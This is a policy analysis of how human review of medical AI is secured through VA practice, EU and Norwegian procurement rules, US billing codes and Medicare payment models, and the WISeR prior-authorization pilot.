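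A doctor could therefore draft a note with the scribe under federal safeguards, then paste a transcript into Copilot and draft a similar note without them. She has the same duty to write an accurate record either way, but only the scribe comes with testing for this task, training in how to check its output and monitoring for patterns of error.

VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. One said the policy was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Their position had some support. The budget office memorandum that requires the safeguards also directs agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, and nobody can test every question that staff might type into a general tool. But the comparison is poor, because a search engine returns links to pages that other people wrote, while a chat tool writes new text that a doctor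 can paste into a patient's record. VA could also have tested a few standard prompts for writing notes without testing every other use.

No one knows how often this happens. The 135 prompts came from staff keen enough to share them, and VA cannot measure clinical use of the tools or identify which existing records were written with help from AI. The inspectors searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and staff may file a report under the harm to the patient without knowing that a chat tool contributed.

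England has an inexpensive partial remedy. NHS England considers it good practice to end a letter or summary with a line stating that an AI scribe helped write it and a professional reviewed it. If VA added a similar line automatically, investigators could at least find the records in question, but they would still have to determine whether the review was adequate.

The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that VA define the permitted clinical uses of chat tools and who oversees them, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to these tools, and add AI to the patient safety programmes. VA agreed with the first recommendation in principle and fully with the other two, and aims to complete all three by April 2027. It also plans penalties for inappropriate use. Penalties may deter careless copying, but they could also discourage staff from admitting that a chat tool contributed to an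 error, which is another reason to make the records traceable.

### How carefully clinicians edit the drafts

Review is more valuable when drafts contain serious mistakes. The inspector general cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.5% of AI output was invented, and 44% of the inventions were major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The software also omitted 3.5% of clinically relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. Multiplying gives rates of about 0.7% for major inventions and 0.6% for major omissions. If the invention rate is also per sentence, and errors are spread evenly, nearly one in five 30-sentence notes would contain a major invention. Error rates depend heavily on the prompt, so other products may do better or worse.

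In these figures, major omissions are about as common as major inventions, and they are harder for a reviewer to find. A clinician who reads "the patient reports chest pain" can ask herself whether the patient said so, but if the draft omits an allergy, nothing on the page will remind her of it.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared AI notes with notes written by people in five simulated cases, The Hospitalist reports. The AI notes scored lower in every case. In a case of acute back pain, they scored 20.3 out of 50, against 43.8 for the human notes. The researchers concluded that clinicians should treat AI notes as drafts that need review and editing. The results support requiring this review, but they do not show how well clinicians do it.

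*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with clinicians' final versions by counting everyday and clinical terms. About 85% of the clinicians (175 people) edited moderately and left 5.5% of sections unchanged. Another 28 edited much more heavily and left 1.7% unchanged.

These clinicians evidently did not sign drafts unread, which is encouraging, but counting terms cannot distinguish corrections from stylistic changes. A doctor who changes "belly" to "abdomen" may still miss a wrong dose in the next line. Some clinicians edited the account of the patient's illness far more than others did, while their edits to the physical examination varied much less. The heavy editors may have been more careful, or they may just have disliked the software's style.

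*Actionable Feedback* (2026) tries to separate these motives. It divides each revised note into "atomic edits", each containing all the changes made for one reason, and uses the language model GPT-4o to describe the clinician's likely intention and label the edit, for example as correcting a factual error or an omission. A hospital could use this method on its own logs to estimate how many of its clinicians' edits correct facts. The labels would be a model's guesses, so somebody should check a sample with the clinicians who made the edits. The method also cannot count errors that clinicians left in, because these produce no edit.

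To measure those, a hospital can plant errors, as in the retinal grading example. It should not put false statements into a real patient's record, so it would have to hire actors to play patients. Suppose 20 clinicians each see five actors and then receive drafts with four deliberate errors apiece, half of them omissions. That makes 400 errors, enough for a useful estimate of how many the clinicians catch. The estimate would be less precise than one from 400 unrelated errors, because one careless clinician could account for many of the misses. At 15 minutes per consultation, including the review, the test would take 25 hours of clinicians' time, which would be expensive for one practice but which a national health service could easily afford.

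Reviewing one draft note straight after seeing an actor is easier for a clinician than reviewing 20 drafts at the end of a clinic. An employer would need to test the second situation to find out whether it can safely let clinicians leave their notes to review together.

### Norway's specification and the three layers of EU law

The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises hospitals on AI purchases of all kinds, so its guidance is more general than England's. Its *Requirements specification* mentions human oversight only when describing the EU AI Act, which will require high-risk systems to be "designed in a way that ensures transparency and human oversight". This wording concerns the product's design and does not specify a reviewer or time for review, so the hospital has to decide both.

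The directorate is firmer about evidence, saying that a hospital must require documents before signing that let it thoroughly assess the system's performance, trustworthiness and safety. The hospital should also ask how the maker tested the system in actual use, on which patients and with what equipment. It therefore complies mainly by reading the maker's documents before the purchase. It may also require logs, and device law requires the supplier of a medical device to keep monitoring the device.

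Those documents will mostly describe the software. A maker can show that its scribe works well in Norwegian clinics without having tested whether doctors notice its errors. Hospitals could address this gap in the functional requirements, which the directorate wants the system's users to define, including how the output appears on screen. Doctors could ask, for example, for a link from each sentence of a note to the part of the transcript that supports it. This would help them check quickly for invented statements, though it would not reveal omissions.

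The directorate also warns that very specific requirements may narrow the choice of products, and suggests describing what users need and letting suppliers propose how to provide it. This is sensible advice about software design, because a hospital may not know the best design for a review screen. It is less persuasive about results, because a hospital can leave the design to suppliers and still require that doctors using the screen catch a certain share of planted errors.

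Since January 2024, Norway has required environmental considerations to carry at least 30% of the weight in public purchases where they are relevant. That leaves less weight for human oversight as a scored criterion, which is a reason for buyers to make an override function a minimum requirement instead.

A hospital buying clinical AI in the EU has to work with three bodies of law. *A Pathway from Law to Care* (Jennifer Viberg Johansson and Santa Slokenberga, 2026) examines how they fit together. Medical device law governs whether a product with a medical purpose may carry the CE mark and go on sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Procurement law governs how the hospital chooses among products, and aims to let suppliers compete openly and on equal terms.

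Viberg Johansson explains on The Ethics Blog that the two sets of product rules cover safety, documentation, risk management and monitoring after sale, but cannot ensure that a system improves care. Hospitals can use procurement to go further than the CE mark by asking for evidence of clinical benefit, setting requirements for diagnostic accuracy, tracking patient outcomes, and finding out how a system performs in their own setting. She also warns that buying on price alone can undermine quality.

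Viberg Johansson and Slokenberga organise their analysis with Donabedian's model, which divides the quality of health care into structures, processes and outcomes. The model also helps identify what an oversight clause leaves out. An edit button and a trained doctor are structures. Whether the doctor compares the draft note with what the patient said is a process, and whether a wrong note leads to a wrong prescription is an outcome. The AI Act's oversight rules deal mostly with structures, so a hospital that wants information about processes and outcomes has to ask for it itself.

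The contract may be the only source of human oversight duties for some AI scribes. If a simple transcription tool is not a medical device, the Act's high-risk rules will normally not require its maker to design it for human oversight, even though doctors could copy its mistakes into patients' records.

Procurement law lets a hospital set demanding tests, but it affects how the hospital runs them. If the hospital wants doctors to try each AI scribe with actors playing patients, it should announce the test and the pass mark in advance and use the same consultations for every bidder. Large suppliers will find it easier to take part than small ones, so the hospital may need to pay for the actors and keep the test short if it wants small suppliers to bid.

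Viberg Johansson thinks purchasing staff need help from clinicians, patients and technical experts to write meaningful quality requirements. A hospital with no such experts to spare will probably rely on the CE mark and a sentence copied from the Act, unless a body such as the Norwegian directorate adds a worked test to its guidance.

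## Payment codes: paying for a clinician's review or for software alone

A hospital that wants doctors to check software has to put the check in its contract, but a public insurer can get the same check through how it calculates fees, without ever mentioning it. If a fee pays for a clinician's time, a clinic can earn it only when a clinician does the work, even where the regulator would let the software do it alone.

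### How a fee can require a clinician

Medicare expresses its fees for doctors in relative value units, which cover the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and liability insurance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in an alert on Medicare's 2026 proposals, points out that the doctor's work counts for most, while software generally falls under practice expenses, along with equipment, supplies and staff time. Much of the value of medical AI lies in reducing or replacing a doctor's interpretation, so the clinic can bill for less as the software takes over more of that work.

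Suppose a clinic receives $36 for a retinal examination, of which $20 pays for the doctor's reading and $16 for the camera, the technician and insurance. If software reads the photograph without a doctor, the clinic no longer receives the $20. The remaining $16 only covers the same costs as before, so if the software's maker charges $25 a photograph, the clinic loses $25 on every patient. The fee therefore works much like an oversight mandate, although the clinic is free to use the software alone if it accepts the loss.

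The American Medical Association (AMA) notes in its *2027 MPFS Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) that CMS proposed for 2027 to allocate a practice's indirect expenses, such as rent and administration, partly according to physician work. Under such a formula, a service that involves no doctor would tend to receive less money for these expenses.

This method is a poor way to secure careful review. In the example, Medicare pays the $20 whether the doctor studies the photograph for three minutes or approves the software's grade in twelve seconds. She earns $400 an hour at the slower pace and $6,000 at the faster one. CMS can cut the fee once it learns that the work takes less time, but it may learn this slowly. According to Wilson Sonsini, CMS's method for practice expenses still relies largely on surveys from the late 2000s, before this kind of software existed.

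### The three classes in Appendix S

To pay for software separately, an insurer needs a description of what the software does and what the clinician still does. American insurers take this description from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the American Medical Association's set of billing codes. In September 2021, the panel that edits the codes accepted Appendix S, which guides applicants for AI service codes. The appendix sets no prices, and a code does not oblige an insurer to pay.

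Appendix S divides AI services into three classes. The table follows a summary in a National Law Review alert on AI billing.

| Class | What the software produces | Must a clinician interpret and report the output? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data that support a clinician's work, in terms such as "risk for" | Yes | Assessment of the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram |
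| Augmentative | A clinically meaningful measure that identifies a particular condition | Conditional | Estimate of how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow |
| Autonomous | A conclusion in the form of a diagnosis or intervention | No | Retinal imaging (code 92229) |

"Conditional" here reflects the risk of paying twice for the same work. A surgeon who uses the coronary estimate to plan an operation may already be paid for the planning, so paying for a separate report on the estimate could mean paying for the same thinking again. But without that report, checking the estimate is left to the surgeon, who can enter it into a plan without questioning it, whereas a doctor who has to report on it must at least consider whether it is plausible.

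The condition appears to be new, since the older wording in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* required a clinician to interpret and report augmentative output in every case. In May 2026 the panel approved a revision that takes effect with the 2027 codes. The revision kept the three classes but based them on the software's output and clinical role instead of the "work performed by the machine". Doctors had asked for clearer guidance on when they must interpret an output and when it can stand alone, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The question comes up more often now, because the code set had one AI code when the panel first took up the appendix in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43 for the code years 2021 to 2028.

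Small differences in wording can determine whether a clinician has to be involved. The older text gave a "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of an autonomous conclusion, but the newer summary treats "likelihood of" as typical of assistive software, whose output a clinician must interpret. A maker that wants a code that needs no clinician therefore has a reason to have its product report a disease instead of a probability, although a probability would tell the doctor more. The FDA's terms of authorisation limit this choice because they specify what the product may claim to detect.

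The appendix also divides autonomous services into three levels, according to what happens after the software has reached its conclusion:

- At Level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a clinician must act to carry them out.
- At Level II, it starts the diagnosis or treatment itself but alerts a clinician, who can override it.
- At Level III, it starts treatment, and a clinician who disagrees has to take the initiative to contest it.

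Under Baum and Laux's test, a clinician is in the loop for treatment at Level I because no treatment happens unless she acts. At Levels II and III she is on the loop, and at Level III she can stop a mistake only if she happens to notice it.

Retinal imaging is at Level I, where any next step needs a clinician's action. This requirement catches false alarms much better than missed disease. If the software reports disease, a clinician has to arrange a referral, and an eye specialist will examine the patient. If it reports no disease, the clinician has nothing to carry out, so nobody has to look at the photograph.

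Other laws may still require human oversight of a service that the codes class as autonomous, as the National Law Review's alert warns.

### What Medicare did with code 92229

After the regulator and the code panel have both accepted software that works alone, an insurer still has to decide how much to pay for it, as Medicare did with code 92229. For 2021, CMS set no national price for the code and left the amount to the regional contractors that handle Medicare claims. The committee that advises on relative values had recommended counting a $25 fee for each AI analysis as a direct expense. CMS declined, as it has generally done with software fees charged per use. For 2022, it set a national value by copying that of an existing code, 92325.

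CMS's caution was reasonable. A practice can spread the price of a camera over thousands of patients, but the software's maker sets a fee for each use, even though analyzing one more photograph may cost it almost nothing. If Medicare covered whatever fee the maker chose, makers would have little reason to keep it low. Copying another service's value avoids that problem, but the price then has no clear connection to what the software costs or achieves. Wilson Sonsini describes reimbursement by this route as generally low.

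Even so, CMS paid for a retinal reading that no clinician had made, which removed the hidden mandate for clinician review for this one service. CMS set the national value about four years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR. The low payment could limit access, which trials of autonomous screening have measured, because a clinic that loses money on each photograph will probably not buy the software.

### The proposed codes for algorithmic analyses

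The AMA has proposed a general framework, called "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses" (CMAA), for services like this one. It would let hospitals bill for software that interprets scans, laboratory results or heart rhythms and produces findings a clinician can act on, without a doctor performing the analysis. The code panel developed the framework after receiving more applications for services that depend entirely on algorithms.

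A CMAA code would not guarantee payment. The AMA usually gives new technologies temporary codes, called Category III, to collect data on their use and results. These codes lapse if the evidence is still insufficient for a permanent code. A code also would not replace FDA authorisation for software that counts as a medical device.

Nursing organisations strongly oppose the proposal. Hospitals spend about $266 billion a year on nurses, roughly 30% of their labour costs, but include nursing in the charge for the room. An analysis of one large academic hospital found 158,475 billable items, none of which was an inpatient nursing charge. Rebecca Love, founder of the Commission for Nurse Reimbursement, fears that spending will favour what appears on the bill, so that AI will look like a source of income and nursing like a cost.

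Critics of the framework also argue that if the AMA can separate the analysis of clinical data into its own service when software does it, it can do the same for nurses. The usual reason for not billing nursing separately is that the work is too complex to divide into services. But the AMA defines the new analyses as producing "medically actionable outputs" from clinical data, which the critics say nurses do on every shift.

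That argument is only partly convincing. Each run of an algorithm has a clear start and end and is logged, whereas a nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse while washing him. Charging separately for such moments could add a lot of paperwork and still leave out most of the nurse's skill.

Love's warning about money is more serious for oversight. Suppose software that monitors heart rhythms raises an alarm, and a nurse finds at the bedside that an electrode has come loose. She has corrected the software's error, but the hospital could bill only for the analysis. It would then have a financial reason to buy more monitoring software, but not to employ enough nurses to answer the alarms. An insurer could counter this by paying for the analysis only if the record shows that a named nurse responded within a set time. Like a signature, though, that entry would not show how carefully she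 checked.

### Medicare's category for medical software

On 2 July 2026, CMS proposed a category for hospital outpatient care called "Software as a Medical Service" (SaMS), for technologies that use algorithmic analysis to support clinical decisions. The earlier name was "Software as a Service", according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (2026). CMS acknowledged that its payment systems were not designed for products whose value comes from algorithms that many patients can use at little extra cost.

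The proposal would place 36 existing billing codes in the category. Medicare normally groups outpatient services by type and pays one rate per group. The proposal would move 21 of the 36 codes from their current groups to groups for new technologies, at rates close to those of 2026. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) aptly compares the arrangement to a holding pen, since CMS would use these rates while it looks for a better way to set them.

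CMS also proposed a new payment label, O1, under which hospitals would receive the full rate for each software service. It asked whether it should instead reduce the payment when a hospital bills for several procedures together. The choice affects hospitals' incentive to run more analyses on each scan. If a hospital runs four algorithms on one scan at $100 each, Medicare would pay $400 at the full rate, or $250 if it halved every payment after the first. Each further analysis may cost the hospital very little in labour.

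The category's most important feature for human oversight is that it does not depend on Appendix S. Its 36 codes include retinal analysis, which needs no interpretation by a clinician; coronary estimates, which need it under certain conditions; and heart risk assessments, which always need it. A hospital therefore cannot conclude from the label O1 that no clinician is needed, and has to look up the individual code.

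The final outpatient rule came out on 4 November 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule that month. The article gives no codes or rates, and adds that officials are still working out how to value some AI services and are asking the industry for advice. CMS has evidently adopted the category in some form, but hospitals should check the list of 36 codes, the O1 label and the interim rates against the final text before relying on them.

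In a related proposal, CMS would move ten codes for analyzing existing laboratory data from Medicare's laboratory fee schedule to outpatient payment, because software can perform these analyses without a certified laboratory once the test results exist. For services billed under the physician fee schedule, regional contractors would set the price, as they once did for code 92229. Patients might owe a share of the cost for tests that used to be free to them, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*.

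CMS also asked for comments, by 14 September 2026, on how Medicare should pay for AI in primary care. Epstein Becker Green's *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine* (2026) lists questions that the request raises, including how payment should reflect a doctor's judgement and responsibility, and how it should cover the costs of validating and monitoring AI. Most fees don't cover those costs. For example, a fee for reading one photograph doesn't cover planting errors among a thousand photographs and counting how many the readers catch. A practice that runs such a test must pay for it and receives the same fee as one that doesn't.

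### The case against paying per service, and the fear of volume

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates digital health products, thinks new codes will not solve the problem. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that fee-for-service, in which an insurer pays for each visit or procedure, suits AI less well as the AI becomes more autonomous. The paper draws on a May 2026 workshop with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies.

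PHTI's main example is treatment for high blood pressure. In ordinary care, a patient brings readings to an appointment and the doctor adjusts the medicine, so a fee per visit fits well. Assistive AI monitors the readings between visits and drafts changes for the doctor to approve. A fee per visit fits this only partly, because some of the useful work happens outside visits. Autonomous AI would adjust the medicine itself, perhaps with a clinician supervising the whole system, leaving almost no visits or clinician time to bill for.

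In a programme at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, staff without clinical licences followed an algorithm to guide patients' treatment at home, under pharmacists' supervision. The results were promising, but the group struggled to expand the programme, partly because it had no lasting source of payment. A payment system that recognises only a doctor's direct work can therefore exclude forms of oversight that need less of scarce experts' time.

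PHTI warns that it could be very expensive for Medicare to create a code for each autonomous service and let clinics bill for it. Unlike a doctor, who can read only so many photographs a day, software can analyse millions at little extra cost. If each analysis earns a fee, hospitals and software companies have a reason to run as many as they can, whether or not patients benefit.

Compulsory review therefore limits spending as well as errors. If a doctor has to approve each analysis, the number of doctors limits the number of bills. PHTI's participants object to this limit because it also restricts access. They accept that Medicare could adapt its existing codes to pay clinicians for supervising AI, but expect patients to face the usual delays as long as a licensed clinician must take part each time. One clinician at the workshop complained that assistive AI creates more work, some of it during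 time that could go to a paid visit.

Paying for a clinician's review may not control spending well. If AI halves the time a doctor needs for each patient and the fee stays the same, the doctor can see twice as many patients and bill Medicare twice as much.

Concern that software will be billed too often is a weak reason to require a clinician's review, because insurers have cheaper ways to limit volume that don't take up a doctor's time. Medicare could pay for one retinal analysis per patient with diabetes per year, and lower the price as the number of analyses grows. The case for compulsory review then depends on whether it helps patients, which evidence can settle.

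PHTI wants insurers to pay for results, start with prices high enough to attract early users, and lower them as costs fall. It also wants payment to account for clinicians' work in supervising AI and assuring its quality. These aims are sensible, but some conflict. PHTI concedes that a low price meant to prevent waste could also deter hospitals from using the software.

PHTI also does not expect existing alternatives to fee-for-service to spread AI by themselves. Under capitation, for example, an insurer pays a fixed amount per patient, so a clinic that saves labour keeps the savings. Yet a survey of 276 organisations that share responsibility for their patients' costs found that only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction. PHTI's explanation is that a clinic has to retrain its staff and pay for the software long before it sees any savings, and that it often has contracts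 with several insurers that pay in different ways. The survey result may not carry over to blood pressure or eye disease, but the explanation is plausible for those too.

### Remote monitoring and the employed nurse

Medicare's experience with remote monitoring supports part of PHTI's warning. Many practices hired outside companies to supply the monitoring devices and the staff who watched the readings, then billed Medicare. Federal inspectors reported that the practitioner who sent the bill might have little involvement in the care. Caroline Pearson, director of the Peterson Center on Healthcare, calls the episode a "cautionary tale" about paying by the volume of services, according to TechTarget's *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*.

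CMS responded with conditions on who does the work. From January 2027, the billing practitioner must start the monitoring at an in-person or video visit and discuss it with the patient there. From 2029, the monitoring staff must also be direct employees under the practitioner's general supervision, though they need not work in the same building. Practices may still buy devices, software and technical support from outside companies, the National Law Review reports.

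CMS reasons that a practitioner cannot adequately oversee staff who work for somebody else. This is often true, but a doctor may discuss every worrying reading with a contracted nurse and never open the reports from a nurse on the practice's payroll. CMS chose a condition that auditors can check from payroll records. Requiring the doctor to respond to serious readings would address oversight more directly, but auditors would have to examine patients' records to enforce it.

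The condition may also leave some patients without monitoring. Industry groups warned that many practices could not run programmes with their own staff, and lobbied successfully for the delay to 2029. These groups represent companies that stand to lose business, but small practices that cannot afford a full-time nurse do face this risk.

The rule does not restrict companies that supply technology without staff, so a practice could replace its contracted nurses with software from the same company. But Medicare pays for staff time, and the software's hours would not count as an employed nurse's hours. Practices therefore have reason to use AI to speed up their nurses' work rather than to replace them. This may be good for patients who need a person to call them, though CMS's aim was to prevent fraud.

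### Paying for outcomes in the ACCESS model

CMS declined to base its remote monitoring rule on outcomes, but it is testing payment based on outcomes in a separate programme, ACCESS. The programme began in July 2026 and will run for ten years. More than 150 organisations are taking part, treating chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, musculoskeletal pain and depression. Medicare pays half in advance and withholds the rest until patients achieve specified results. ACCESS does not require AI and lets each organisation decide how much of the work people do.

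PHTI expects the low payments to lead organisations to rely heavily on automation. It also expects most of the growth to come from new companies, because participants cannot collect other Medicare payments for the same patients, and a traditional clinic that joined would have to give up its ordinary fees for them.

ACCESS removes the hidden mandate entirely. A company may employ clinicians to check every change of medicine, but it has a financial reason to do so only if the check improves the results Medicare measures. Suppose it receives $100 in advance for each patient and another $100 for each one whose blood pressure reaches the target, and a check that costs $30 a patient raises the number who reach it from 60 in 100 to 65. For every 100 patients, the company would spend $3,000 to earn another $500, so it would probably drop the check.

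That might be the right decision if the check helped only those five patients, but the clinicians might also have prevented two patients from fainting on too strong a dose. The company would earn nothing for this unless Medicare counted fainting as a result. Outcome payments are therefore weakest at protecting patients from rare harms, which hardly affect an average. Medicare could measure such harms too, or require a clinician's check only for the riskiest changes, such as a large increase in dose for a frail patient.

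The risk is greater because the FDA has relaxed its conditions for some of the same products. Under a linked pilot called TEMPO, it may allow certain digital devices into ACCESS before it has authorised them for sale, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA Unveil a Digital Health Pilot for Chronic Conditions*. For these devices, neither authorisation nor payment would necessarily ensure that a clinician oversees the software's use with patients. Professional licensing and liability law would still apply, but liability law mostly takes effect after a patient has been harmed.

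A roadmap CMS issued in November 2026 proposes outcome-based payment for AI in managing chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, according to Bettelheim and Owens. CMS would start with lower-risk uses, allow more autonomy where the evidence supports it, and judge AI by whether it is "better than today". The administration also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care, and major insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar structure by 2028.

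Outcome payment will be harder to apply to these new areas. PHTI notes that this kind of payment requires an outcome that an insurer can measure and attribute to a particular treatment, and that primary care patients often have several conditions and see several clinicians. Retinal screening poses a further difficulty because it may take years to learn whether patients keep their sight, which is the outcome that matters. An insurer would have to pay for something it can observe sooner, such as whether patients with a positive result saw a specialist. That measure would reward a company for following up the disease its software found but would not penalize it for the disease the software missed. To protect patients whose disease was missed, the insurer could pay people to re-read a random sample of the negative results, as the English screening programme already does.

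## Human review when a public insurer's AI recommends refusal

An insurer can also use AI to decide whether to pay for a treatment. It often does so through prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, use prior authorization extensively. Traditional Medicare required it for only a short list of services until January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

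CMS chose one technology company in each state to review more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The company's software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal.

### From request to refusal

Suppose a pain specialist in Ohio wants to give a patient an epidural injection. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out what happens next:

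1. The specialist sends the patient's records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims.
2. Software compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules. If they match, it can approve the request, and Medicare will pay as long as the eventual bill is in order.
3. If the software does not approve, it can only flag the request for a clinician with relevant expertise, who approves or refuses it.
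4. After a refusal, the specialist can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
5. She can also give the injection anyway, after warning the patient that Medicare will probably not pay. Once Medicare has denied the claim, she or the patient can appeal.

The company normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

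The specialist may skip the request and bill after the injection, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a clinician examines every such claim, so the software cannot approve one alone. This route is risky for the specialist, who may wait weeks or months to learn whether Medicare will pay for work she has already done. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, argues that this leaves doctors and patients with no real choice but to ask first.

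CMS imposed WISeR's clinician review requirement as a buyer. The requirement applies to the six companies because they agreed to CMS's terms. If a company breaks those terms, CMS can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or end the agreement.

### Why a machine may approve but not refuse

Private insurers have also accepted an arrangement that requires human review only for refusals. According to CMS, they pledged to be approving most requests immediately by 2027 and to have a medical professional review every refusal made on clinical grounds. The pledge covers Medicare Advantage.

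The best reason for requiring human review only for refusals is that the specialist has already examined her patient and decided that he needs the injection. An automatic approval follows her decision, but an automatic refusal overrules it. Requiring a clinician to confirm the refusal means that only another trained person can overrule her. Automatic approval also spares patients a wait when nobody disputes that they qualify.

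This reasoning is weakest when the treating doctor is careless or wants the fee. Such a doctor might request a nerve stimulator for a patient who cannot benefit from it, and the implant might become infected after the software approves it. The doctor's request is poor evidence that the patient needs the device, and the patient is unlikely to complain about an approval. A clinician at the insurer might have been the only independent person to look at the records before the operation. CMS cites a study estimating that treatment by providers whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients.

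Still, WISeR's automatic approvals leave this patient no worse off than before. Reviewers manually checked fewer than 1% of Medicare claims, according to a 2016 figure in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Without the pilot, Medicare would almost certainly have paid for the stimulator without anyone checking. This defence does not apply to an insurer whose clinicians used to read every request and which now lets software approve most of them, because its patients would lose a check they used to have.

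A contractor can also satisfy the one-sided rule by approving everything. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve all requests automatically until the software was ready. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that obtained the correspondence by suing CMS for its records, quotes the company as calling this "the only path available." Under this plan, clinicians would have had no refusals to review, and nobody would have protected patients from harmful procedures.

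A better rule would keep automatic approval and have clinicians re-check a random sample, as the English eye screening programme does with normal results. The sample could be larger for implants and surgery than for injections. If a company approved 10,000 requests a year, re-checking a random 5% at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours. These checks would show how often the software approves treatments it should not, and which doctors keep requesting them, though they would not protect every patient.

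CMS plans to relax the check on approvals further. Its proposed "gold card" would exempt doctors from review once the companies approve at least 90% of their requests. This would save honest doctors a lot of paperwork, but if software made most of those approvals, its mistakes would affect which doctors qualify.

### What the clinician sees

CMS promised at the launch that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision to refuse (CMS (2025)). Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says that its technology only automates approvals. Yet HEALTH CARE un-covered, citing the Washington Post, reports that federal and company officials estimated that only about 62% of Texas requests were approved at the first attempt.

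An insurer's software may approve the requests it can and leave the rest to clinicians, who refuse many of them. A clinician who receives only those remaining requests knows that the software did not approve them, so she may reasonably assume that each one is probably defective, even if the screen shows no recommendation. If she is also short of time, she can easily look for the defect and stop there.

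TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a similar argument from critics of WISeR, who say a licensed clinician is not enough of a safeguard because busy clinicians tend to defer to AI. A licence does not guarantee that the reviewer has enough time to evaluate the request or the authority to override the software, both of which EFF says are also necessary.

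Mixing the random sample of approved requests into the clinicians' ordinary work would help with this too. If the software would have approved a fifth of the requests on a clinician's list, she could no longer take a request's being there as a sign that something was wrong with it. CMS could then compare her decisions on the two groups. A clinician who refused many requests that met the coverage rules would stand out, as would one who never departed from the software's recommendations. The companies would have to pay for the extra reviews, and patients in the sample would wait longer unless the approval took effect at once.

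### Paying the contractor for refusals

The clinician works for a company that earns money when Medicare does not pay. Medicare's regional contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide, but GAO explains that WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they avert. A person quoted by Think Global Health says such arrangements are common in health care deals funded by private equity but not in government programmes.

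To calculate the company's payment, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in the region has the procedure and subtracts a discount for refusals the regional contractor would have made anyway. It then multiplies the result by the company's percentage share and adjusts the payment for the accuracy and speed of the company's decisions. EFF puts the share at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

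For a $5,000 procedure with a 3% discount and a 20% share, the company would earn $970 from a refusal and nothing from an approval.

CMS included several protections against unjustified refusals. The company receives only one payment per patient for a given procedure, however often the doctor resubmits the request, so it reviews each resubmission at its own expense. It loses the payment if a later request or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company that gets too many wrong.

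These protections depend heavily on doctors and patients persisting. A wrong refusal that nobody contests earns the company as much as a correct one. Patients who are frail, or whose doctors have no staff to handle the paperwork, are probably the least likely to contest a refusal, so the company loses least by refusing them.

The audits take place whether or not anyone complains, but the financial penalty for a poor result looks small. EFF reports that, according to a guide in the released records, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. In the example, a company that made 1,000 refusals with a good score would earn $970,000. If it refused another 200 borderline requests and lost 10% of its pay for inaccuracy, it would earn about $1,048,000. Ignoring the cost of reviews, a company facing that 10% cut earns more if it increases the number of refusals that stand by more than about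 11%. Only the threat of a corrective plan, withheld payment or termination would then deter it.

This does not show that any clinician has refused a request in order to earn money for her employer. She may have a fixed salary and know nothing about the formula. But her employer can tilt her decisions without telling her to refuse, because it decides how many cases she must finish in a day, what the software shows her and whether she keeps her job.

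CMS could remove most of this conflict by paying the same rate for each completed review whether the clinician approves or refuses. It could instead leave the software with the companies and have the regional contractors' clinicians decide on the flagged requests. Under the present arrangement, CMS pays little if the companies save nothing, and it would lose that advantage. It would also have to guard against companies approving every request quickly to collect fees, but it already has audits for that.

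### Refusals, reversals and delays in the first months

Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records EFF released. One, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. These figures alone cannot establish whether the companies were too strict, because CMS chose procedures it already suspected were overused, and many doctors will have sent incomplete records while the programme was new.

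A reversal rate would be more informative, but no overall rate for WISeR has been published. The companies must report to CMS how often they reverse a refusal after a doctor resubmits the request, so CMS should be able to publish an overall rate. In June 2026, Representative DelBene's office (2026) complained that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data.

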